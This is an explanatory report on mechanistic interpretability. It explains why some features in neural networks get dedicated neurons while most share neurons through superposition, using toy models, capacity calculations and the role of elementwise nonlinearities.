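# Why some features get dedicated neurons while most share them

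## What does it mean for a feature to have its own neuron?

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, many of which contain neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have long looked at what makes individual neurons respond. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons in its early layers that detect curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these with the much messier neurons of language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous word or word piece contains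 a comma.

Neurons dedicated to a single feature are a minority. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice, and cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of their neuron's variance. Explaining why some features get their own neurons when most have to share involves both the mathematics of these layers and the statistics of what they learn.

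### Neurons inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through alternating attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers work on each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as "reading" from the stream through a linear projection and "writing" to it by adding a vector, while the stream itself does no processing. The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the final residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

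The neurons sit in the MLP layers. For a normalised residual vector $x$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Neuron $j$ has one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ as its input weights and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$ as its output weights. The dot product of $x$ with the input weights measures how far $x$ points in their direction, and the bias shifts the level at which the neuron switches on. The activation function $\sigma$ is applied to their sum to give the neuron's activation. This function may be ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or GELU, a smooth variant. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

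A neuron's input side determines when it fires. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ approximates the effect of its output side on the logits. For instance, one GPT-2 neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. One side may be easier to describe than the other.

Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use a gated variant. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, each neuron then has three weight vectors, and its activation is

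$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

where Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU (Gemma uses GELU in its place). Unlike an ordinary ReLU neuron, this one can have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output weights from the stream. Write $g$ and $u$ for the two dot products. When $g$ is large and positive, Swish($g$) is close to $g$, so

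$$a \approx gu = \tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right].$$

The activation is therefore most positive for inputs along $w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ and most negative for inputs along the vectors' difference. Accordingly, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each gated neuron as two features, one per sign. A neuron with one clear meaning when positive and another when negative would look like a mix of features to anyone who analyzed both signs together.

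### Features, directions and two ways to mix them

The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three: any function of the input; any property that people can understand; and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron. The paper leans towards the last, but using it to ask why features get neurons would be circular, because it defines a feature by whether it would get one. A more neutral definition is that a feature is a property of the input, or an intended effect on the output, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. This definition includes effects on the output because, as Elhage and colleagues (2022) note, language models also contain "action" neurons that help to produce certain words.

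Calling a feature a direction means that the activation vector is a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and $v_i$ is its direction. A neuron is one coordinate axis of the space in which $h$ lives. A monosemantic neuron (also "dedicated" or "clean") serves one feature only, or very nearly so, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features.

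That definition depends on what counts as "unrelated". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, such as a cutlery neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons, but concede that the distinction is subjective for now. A reader of Chan's post worried that a researcher who knew no thermodynamics might think a direction that tracks entropy is polysemantic, because it rises with temperature and also when two gases mix.

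Two different arrangements produce mixed neurons, and a two-dimensional plot shows the difference. For a layer with two neurons, let the horizontal axis be the input to neuron 1's activation function and the vertical axis the input to neuron 2's. If feature A points right, (1, 0), and feature B points up, (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature.

If we now turn both arrows 45 degrees anticlockwise, A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71), so each feature affects both neurons. The arrows are still at right angles, so their dot product is zero and a linear readout along A's arrow recovers the strength of A exactly, whatever B is doing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same rotation in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that neurons can look mixed even when the representation has lost no information.

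In the other arrangement, three features share the same sheet, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. Any two arrows have a dot product of −½, so if A alone is active at strength 1, a readout along B's arrow gives −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference. A ReLU after the readout would remove the negative value, so the scheme works well when features appear one at a time. But if all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and no readout can distinguish "all three" from "none". Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Rotating the sheet cannot undo it, because at most two of the three arrows can lie along the two axes. Larger spaces can fit many more features with little interference, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

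*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows rotated and overlapping arrows side by side, then studies only the overlap. Chan's post argues for distinguishing polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. One of Chan's examples shows that a rotation can be useful. A natural way for a ReLU layer to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ is to approximate $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtract the second from the first. The neurons then respond to sums and differences, which are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees, so they fire when either number is large, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chan had no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and suspected that superposition accounts for a substantial share of polysemanticity. A review, *Understanding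 AI from the Inside* (2026), still cautions that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition.

The rotated drawing also shows that a dedicated dimension and a dedicated neuron are different things. After the rotation, feature A still has a dimension to itself, since no other feature's direction overlaps with it, but it has no neuron to itself. The reverse is also possible. If A is (0.71, 0.71) again and B is (0, 1), neuron 1 responds only to A, but A and B overlap on neuron 2, so A has no dedicated dimension. A feature gets both only when it lies wholly on one neuron and no other feature uses that neuron.

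Papers in this area often do not clearly distinguish between a feature having its own dimension and having its own neuron. Scherlis and colleagues describe features as represented "monosemantically" when they have full capacity, meaning a whole dimension each. Capacity does not change under rotation, so it does not depend on whether a feature aligns with a neuron. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" as shorthand for less superposition, though it states that neurons are still polysemantic when features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. A result showing that a feature has its own dimension therefore does not establish that it has its own neuron.

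### Where the axes mean something

Whether it makes sense to ask about individual axes at all depends on the part of the network. A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture singles out, and in theory the residual stream has none. Take any rotation $Q$, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace every residual vector $x$ by $Qx$. Replace each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and each writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The neurons then receive

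$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top)(Qx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

the same numbers as before, and with the unembedding adjusted in the same way the model gives the same outputs. Every coordinate of the stream has changed and the function has not.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) states this invariance as a theorem for transformers that use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its size, and builds a compression method on it. Older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this step singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. However, simple algebra can move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

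Trained models do not quite follow the theory, because individual coordinates of their residual streams are special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that normalises its updates separately for each dimension. On this explanation, the preference comes from training rather than from the function that the architecture computes.

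The same trick fails inside an MLP layer. Rotating the neurons' inputs $z$ by some $R$ and undoing the rotation afterwards leaves the layer's output unchanged only if $R^\top\sigma(Rz) = \sigma(z)$. When $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, this holds if $R$ only renumbers the neurons, a symmetry that *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses, but not for rotations in general.

On the two-neuron sheet, suppose the arrows for A and B are at 45 degrees to the axes and ReLU acts on both coordinates. If B alone is active at strength 2, the input is (−1.41, 1.41) and the output is (0, 1.41). If A and B are both active at strength 1, the input and output are both (0, 1.41). Nothing computed from these two activations alone can distinguish the two cases. With the arrows back on the axes, the same cases give (0, 2) and (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. An elementwise function like ReLU therefore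 makes the axes matter and puts some pressure on training to align features with them. But a layer can have a privileged basis and still have many polysemantic neurons.

### Clean to a degree

Real neurons seldom divide neatly into those that represent one feature and those that represent several. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Many of the neurons had one large weight, for a "primary" feature, and smaller weights for "secondary" ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features.

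Language models show the same pattern. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with more interpretable parts. The neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder units when judged only on their strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activation. A neuron's weaker responses can also be meaningful. For example, the "alphabet neurons" in GPT-2 activate most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The number of dedicated neurons found in a model therefore depends on how strict the measure is and whether it considers only the strongest activations.

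### Four candidate explanations

The simplest proposal is that a feature gets its own neuron when representing it badly would greatly raise the loss, the error that training minimises. If so, deleting a neuron that represents one feature should raise the loss more than deleting a neuron in the same layer that represents several, even if the single-feature neuron seldom fires.

A feature's frequency, like its importance, may affect whether it gets its own neuron. A feature that is active on many inputs has many chances to interfere with other features that share its neuron, so common features should get dedicated neurons and rare ones, such as the name of a minor public figure, should share. Researchers can vary importance and frequency independently in toy models, where importance is a weight in the loss and frequency is the probability that a feature is nonzero. The two are hard to separate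 in a trained language model, because a common feature has more chances to affect the loss.

Each neuron has one activation function. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) argue that two features that need separate thresholds will therefore interfere with each other if they share a neuron. This nonlinear gate explanation predicts dedicated neurons where an elementwise function acts, but not in the residual stream. It predicts them especially for features that the layer has to compute rather than just store or pass along.

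According to the output-role explanation, the neuron's direct effect on the next token is what matters. A neuron has a single output vector, so it raises or lowers the scores of the same tokens whatever activated it, and near the end of the network few layers remain to correct an unwanted change. If so, clean neurons should be common in late layers, and multiplying their output weights by the unembedding should pick out one coherent set of tokens. The inputs that activate them might have less in common.

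These explanations are compatible, but importance, frequency and output role can only explain why a feature would get a direction free of interference. Explaining why that direction aligns with a single neuron also requires the nonlinearity, leaving aside side effects of training such as Adam's. If an MLP layer had no activation function, one could rotate its neurons, compensate in $W_{\text{out}}$, and leave every logit unchanged, however important or frequent the features were and whatever tokens they promoted.

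## How do importance and frequency decide which features get a whole dimension?

Two toy models from 2022 supply most of the theory of how importance and frequency can earn a feature a dedicated dimension.

### The ReLU output model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues generate lists of $N$ feature values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$. Each value is nonzero with activation probability $p$, in which case it is uniform between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list through $D < N$ dimensions and then rebuild it:

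$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the same matrix does both the packing and the unpacking. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, a number that the researcher sets.

A trained model treats each feature in one of three ways. If the column $W_i$ has a length near zero, the model does not represent the feature and outputs its average value through the bias $b_i$. If $W_i$ has a length near one and is at right angles to every other column, the feature has a dedicated dimension. If $W_i$ is long but overlaps with other columns, the feature shares dimensions with other features.

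Without the final ReLU, sharing never pays. For a closely related linear model, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. In the linear model, representing more than $D$ features never lowers the total loss, so the $D$ most important features get a dimension each and the rest are not represented.

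The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference when only one feature is active, as with the three arrows at 120 degrees. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it also shrinks the true signals.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances that fell by 30% from each feature to the next. When features were always active, the five most important got dedicated dimensions. As features became rarer, the less important ones started to share dimensions, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important kept their own. When features were rarest, all of them shared dimensions.

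### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, and is simple enough to solve by hand. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance $I$, and each is active with probability $p$.

One option is to ignore the second feature, with $W = [1, 0]$. The model then recovers the first feature perfectly, and the best constant guess for the second is its mean, $p/2$. The cost is $I$ times the second feature's variance. Its mean square is $p/3$, so the cost is

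$$I\left(\frac p3 - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

Another option is to store the two as opposites, with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 come back as 0.5 and 0. Both are active with probability $p^2$, and the smaller of two uniform values has a mean square of 1/6, so the cost is

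$$\frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}.$$

Sharing beats ignoring the second feature when

$$p < \frac{2I}{1+2.5I}.$$

Two equally important features should therefore share a dimension if each is active less than about 57% of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 16%.

The threshold is the same when the second feature is ten times as important as the first. Dropping the first feature then gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, while sharing gives $11p^2/6$, which is smaller when $p$ is below $4/25 = 0.16$. So if one of two features is ten times as important as the other, it keeps the dimension to itself unless each is active on fewer than about 16% of inputs. If it is a hundred times as important, the threshold is about 2%.

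If each feature is active with probability $p$, the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to $p$, while the loss from sharing is proportional to $p^2$, because sharing only does harm when both features are active at once. Sharing therefore becomes better than dropping a feature once both are rare enough, however unequal their importance.

This depends on the nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues analyze a version where each feature is either 0 or 1. They find that, no matter how rare the features are, the best linear readout of an opposite pair recovers only half of each feature's variance, which is no better than recovering all of one feature's variance and none of the other's.

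Elhage and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with trained models. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten models at each setting. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, has regions where the second feature is ignored, shares the dimension, or gets all of it. The boundaries between these regions are mostly abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross.

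In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found an arrangement missing from the map, in which both features point in the same direction and each output is a blend of the two. It appears when features are common and both are important. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two separate minima, so training can end in the worse one. The starting point of training may then partly determine which feature gets the dimension.

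### Capacity as a budget

With many features, "shared" covers a wide range of arrangements, so it helps to measure how much of a dimension each feature has. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j=i$, so $C_i$ is 1 when no other column overlaps with $W_i$. Each member of an opposite pair has capacity 1/2, each of three equal arrows at 120 degrees has capacity 2/3, and an ignored feature has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "feature dimensionality". When they gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (a pair) and 2/5 (a pentagon).

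The capacities in a layer can add up to at most $D$, so training has to divide a limited total among the features. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as a standard constrained optimisation problem. If more capacity never raises the loss, the best solution uses all the available capacity. Any two features that share must also have the same marginal value, meaning that giving either one a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving some capacity from one to the other would lower the loss.

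But a feature's capacity must be between 0 and 1. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above the common level at a capacity of 1, and it gets none if its marginal value is below that level even at 0. This explains why so many features end up at exactly 0 or 1.

The allocation also depends on whether returns diminish or increase as a feature gets more of a dimension. If they diminish, the first half of a dimension is worth more than the second half, so it is better to spread dimensions across features. If they increase, half a dimension is worth less than half as much as a whole one, and in the best solution no features share a dimension.

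### What the quadratic model predicts

To get actual numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a model whose neurons square their inputs. The target is a single number, $y = \sum_i a_i x_i^2$, and the model has to approximate it with only $D$ neurons:

$$\tilde y = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (w_j\cdot x)^2 + b,$$

where $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W$. The features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

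$$(k-1)\sum_i\left(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - a_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

Here $k$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which for these features is the average of $x_i^4$. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is usually zero must take large values when active to have variance 1, so rare features have high kurtosis. If the active values are uniform around zero, $k = 9/(5p)$. Interference depends on products of two different features, and the mean square of these products stays at 1 however rare the features are. So when features are rarer, the benefit of representing each one is larger relative to the harm from interference.

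The optimal capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,a_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $D$. A feature gets a whole dimension if $a_i$ is at least $\lambda$, and nothing if $a_i$ is at most $2\lambda/(k-1)$. This holds for $k$ above 3, which for the uniform features means $p$ below 0.6. At lower kurtosis returns no longer diminish, and the $D$ features with the largest $a_i$ get a dimension each.

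Consider six features and three neurons, where five features have $a_i = 1$ and the sixth has $a_i = V$. The sixth feature gets a dedicated dimension when

$$V \ge \frac{5(k-1)}{2k+4}$$

and nothing when $V \le 10/(3k+1)$.

| Activation probability | Kurtosis | Ignored when $V$ is at most | Dedicated when $V$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |
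| approaching 0 | unlimited | 0 | 2.5 |

At a kurtosis of 3, the feature jumps from nothing to a whole dimension as $V$ passes 1. Rarer features share a dimension over a very wide range of $V$, mainly because they are worth including even when $V$ is tiny.

The upper threshold levels off at $(N-1)/(D-1)$, which is close to $N/D$ in a large model. This is because when $k$ is very large, $C_i$ is $a_i/\lambda$, so each feature's share of the budget is proportional to its $a_i$. The average share is $D/N$, so a feature needs an $a_i$ about $N/D$ times the average to reach a full dimension, provided that few features are already at the limit.

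Scherlis and colleagues call $a_i$ the feature's importance, but it is a coefficient in the target, not a weight on the loss. Leaving the feature out adds $(k-1)a_i^2$ to the loss, so a feature with 2.5 times the usual coefficient has 6.25 times the usual effect on the loss. With 100 features per dimension, the threshold of 100 on the coefficient corresponds to a factor of 10,000 in the effect on the loss.

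### How many features would get a dimension?

The importance of real features presumably falls off gradually, and many quantities in language follow Zipf's law, under which the item at rank $i$ has a size proportional to $1/i$. The following example is this report's calculation, based on the quadratic model in the limit of high kurtosis. Suppose that 100,000 equally rare features have $a_i = 1/i$ and must fit into 1,000 dimensions. If the first $m$ get a dimension each, then $\lambda \approx 1/m$ and every later feature gets a share of $m/i$. The budget requires

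$$m + \sum_{i=m+1}^{100{,}000}\frac{m}{i} \;\approx\; m\left(1+\ln\frac{100{,}000}{m}\right) = 1{,}000,$$

which gives $m \approx 130$. About 130 features have dedicated dimensions, and the other 99,870 share the remaining 870. The feature at rank 1,000 has about 13% of a dimension, and the one at rank 10,000 about 1.3%. The features must be much rarer than one input in 850 for the limit to apply, since otherwise the least important would get nothing.

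The number of dedicated features depends heavily on how steeply importance falls. If the *loss* from leaving out a feature is proportional to $1/i$, then $a_i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt i$, and the same calculation gives two dedicated features instead of 130. The figure of 130 is therefore not an estimate for any real network. But in both versions, a small minority of features get their own dimension and nearly all the others share.

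### Where the two models disagree

Scherlis and colleagues also ran the ReLU output model with six features. With three dimensions, a feature could remain shared even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with five dimensions or in the quadratic model.

The two-feature arithmetic suggests an explanation. Three dimensions can hold six features as three opposite pairs. Giving the important feature its own dimension would leave five features in two dimensions. The model would have to drop one of them or arrange them so that they interfere even when active alone, and either would add loss proportional to $p$. Leaving the important feature in its pair adds loss proportional to its importance times $p^2$. The importance needed to win a dimension therefore grows like $1/p$ and isn't capped at 2.5. With five dimensions, only one pair of features has to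 share a dimension. Two unimportant features can form that pair, so the important feature only has to matter a little more than they do to get its own dimension.

High importance alone does not guarantee a feature its own dimension. The outcome also depends on whether the other features can be represented in the remaining dimensions, and on which nonlinearity is used to read the features out.

### Why frequency counts twice

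So far every feature has had the same activation probability. Now let the two features in the one-dimensional example have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and importances $I_1$ and $I_2$. The expected loss is $I_2(p_2/3 - p_2^2/4)$ if the model drops the second feature and $(I_1+I_2)\,p_1p_2/6$ if it stores the two as opposites.

A feature's frequency appears in both expressions, so it raises the cost of dropping the feature and also the cost of sharing. For the second feature these two effects almost cancel, because sharing wins when

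$$p_1 < \frac{2I_2}{I_1+I_2}\left(1-\tfrac34 p_2\right).$$

If the second feature is rare, whether it shares the first feature's dimension depends almost entirely on how common the first one is. Suppose the first is ten times as important as the second. If the first is active on 20% of inputs, it has the dimension to itself, however rare the second is. If the first is active on 10% of inputs, it shares the dimension when the second is rare.

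This explains why features share more when they all become rarer. The chance of a collision falls faster than the value of representing each feature. It also explains the seemingly conflicting result that a feature gets more space when it alone becomes more common, since it then collides more often with whatever overlaps it.

Elhage and colleagues showed the second effect with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time. The best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

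Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied frequency and importance together, again with five features and two dimensions, and trained eight models for each setting. When the most important features were also the most common, they got dedicated dimensions. When the most important features were the rarest, every feature the models represented shared a dimension. Random assignment gave a mixture. These are small tests in a blog post, but like the arithmetic, they suggest that an important feature gets its own dimension much more easily if it is often active.

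Jain did not expect the result of a fourth setting, in which features were equally important but differed in frequency. The models dropped the few *most* common features and shared the space among the rest. One reader suggested that the bias can account for a feature that is nearly always present. Another suggested that common features take up room that several rarer ones could use.

The loss from dropping a feature that is active with probability $p$ is $p/3 - p^2/4$. It rises until $p = 2/3$ and then falls, because the feature's average value becomes a better guess. Dropping a feature that is always active therefore causes less loss than dropping one that is active half the time.

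The most frequent feature need not be the first to get a dimension. Suppose two dimensions are available for five equally important features, one active on 95% of inputs and the other four on 20%. The loss is about 0.118 if the model drops the common feature and pairs up the other four, 0.127 if it gives the common feature its own dimension, pairs two of the others and drops the last two, and 0.133 if it pairs the common feature with a rarer one. These figures cover only the simplest arrangements, and at lower frequencies the common feature is kept.

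### Larger models with unequal frequencies

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the ReLU output model on thousands of features with equal importances. The features' frequencies fell as a power of rank, resembling those of language. The results depended on weight decay, a term in the training rule that shrinks the weights. With enough weight decay, the model represented roughly the $D$ most frequent features, nearly free of interference, and ignored the rest. When they reversed the term so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length one, the model represented all the features, and their vectors all overlapped. The most frequent features tended to have longer vectors and smaller overlaps.

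The same data can thus produce dedicated dimensions or none, depending on a training setting. Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models resembled the case with no dedicated dimensions. If they are right, a frequent feature in these models probably gets a larger share of a dimension than a rare feature does, but seldom a whole dimension.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, asked how wide the hidden layer must be for the model to represent every feature. They used 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, identical features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors of almost zero length. Since the features were identical, which group each one joined must have been due to chance. The narrow models still represented more features than they had dimensions,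 so a represented feature did not necessarily have a dimension to itself.

The width needed to represent every feature grows roughly as $E\ln(N/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features. As in the two-feature example, ignoring a feature adds error in proportion to how often it is active, while the interference from sharing grows with the square of that frequency and shrinks with width. When Guo and colleagues made frequencies unequal, the more frequent features were represented first and took up more space, and the model needed a greater width to represent them all.

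*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the toy model with as many dimensions as features, and every feature got a dedicated dimension at all seven sparsity levels. In other set-ups, features can share neurons even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features shared dimensions even when each was inactive only 30% of the time. The same experiments produced an arrangement in which every feature overlapped slightly with very many others. Each feature had a small capacity, as an ignored feature would, but its vector was long. Capacity alone doesn't distinguish such features from ignored ones, so anyone who measures it should measure vector length too.

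*Spectral Superposition* (2026) finds that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity. It also proves that when they do, the features split into subspaces at right angles to one another and are evenly balanced within each. A feature gets a dedicated dimension when it is the only one in its subspace.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove how well features that are either on or off can share dimensions. With $N$ well-spread directions in $D$ dimensions, a ReLU readout identifies exactly which features are on, with high probability, as long as the average number that are on stays well below $D/\log N$. A guarantee for *every* input holds only up to around $\sqrt D$ active features. Sharing is therefore reliable on typical inputs but can fail on rare ones. A dedicated dimension would be most useful for a feature where occasional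 errors are very harmful, although the theorems do not distinguish between features.

### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same images, and a text is rarely in both French and Korean. The two-feature example used $p^2$ only as the chance that both features are active. If that chance is $q$ instead, storing the features as opposites gives a loss of $(1+I)q/6$. Features that never occur together have $q = 0$, so they can share a dimension with no loss. If two equally important features always occur together, $q = p$ and the loss is $p/3$, which is more than the loss from dropping one of them at any frequency.

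The experiments of Elhage and colleagues follow this pattern. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, features that always occurred together were at right angles, and features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. With three co-occurring pairs, there was no room for right angles, so the two features in each pair pointed in similar directions. As the features became more common, the two features in each pair merged, one pair after another, until the model represented only the sum of each pair.

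In a larger model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten co-occurring features, the features within each group were nearly at right angles to one another, and the overlaps were between the groups. By the capacity formula, each feature had well under a whole dimension, but the features it occurred with barely interfered with it.

Overlap can even be useful when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a ReLU model can arrange such features so that activity in one helps to reconstruct the other. In one experiment, the correlations among 12 features followed a circle. With few dimensions, the model kept the directions of greatest shared variation, as a linear model would. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference.

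Correlation can therefore make a feature more likely to get its own dimension or more likely to merge with correlated features, depending on how many dimensions are available. Two features with the same importance and frequency may have quite different capacities because they occur alongside different features.

### Dimensions without neurons

None of this says which *neuron* a feature will use. The hidden space of the ReLU output model, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis: one can replace $W$ with $OW$ for any rotation $O$. Since

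$$(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top O^\top O\,W = W^\top W,$$

every output stays the same, and so does the loss.

The quadratic model has the same symmetry, even though it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. Apart from the bias, its output is the equally weighted sum of the neurons' squares. This is the squared length of $Wx$, which a rotation does not change.

The theory constrains how mixed the neurons must be. Scherlis and colleagues point out that if features share dimensions in small groups, some rotation of the layer would give neurons that each respond to only a few features. For instance, two features that point in opposite directions could share a single neuron. The ReLU output model tends to form such small groups. The quadratic model puts all its shared features into one large group, so they mix on many neurons however the layer is rotated. But nothing in either model makes training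 favor the rotation with the least mixing.

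## Why would a feature line up with a single neuron?

The toy models so far leave the hidden space free to rotate, but an elementwise activation function does not. Suppose a layer has to rectify two signed features, which means outputting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. This is easy if each neuron receives one feature. If we rotate the features by 45 degrees instead, neuron 1 receives $0.71(x_1-x_2)$ and neuron 2 receives $0.71(x_1+x_2)$. Four simple inputs then give these activations:

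| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

No weighted sum of the two activations plus a constant matches the target. The second row requires the constant to be zero and the last two rows require both weights to be zero, so the sum is 0 in the first row, where the target is 1. With two neurons, each feature therefore has to be alone on its neuron when rectification is applied.

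A feature that the layer only passes along doesn't need to line up with a neuron. Suppose two features, each between −1 and 1, are rotated across two neurons. A bias of 2 on each neuron keeps its input positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer can subtract the bias and rotate back. An MLP layer in a transformer seldom needs to do this, because the residual stream carries existing features past it.

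Combining features also requires a gate. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 only when both are on. This neuron takes two features as input and represents their conjunction, which is a single feature. The argument therefore predicts dedicated neurons for the features a layer computes, but not for the input features it combines.

### Copying features through a ReLU

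Elhage and colleagues tested how a nonlinearity affects alignment by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their earlier model:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The network had 10 features and 5 neurons, and each feature was 25% less important than the one before it. For each activation probability, 1,000 networks were trained and the one with the lowest loss was examined. When features were common, the neurons were monosemantic. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks had both kinds. Even features that shared neurons were typically represented by a specific set of them.

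However, this network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU doesn't help. The features line up with neurons because the ReLU would damage them otherwise. For example, two features can no longer share a neuron by taking opposite signs, since the ReLU would always set the negative one to zero.

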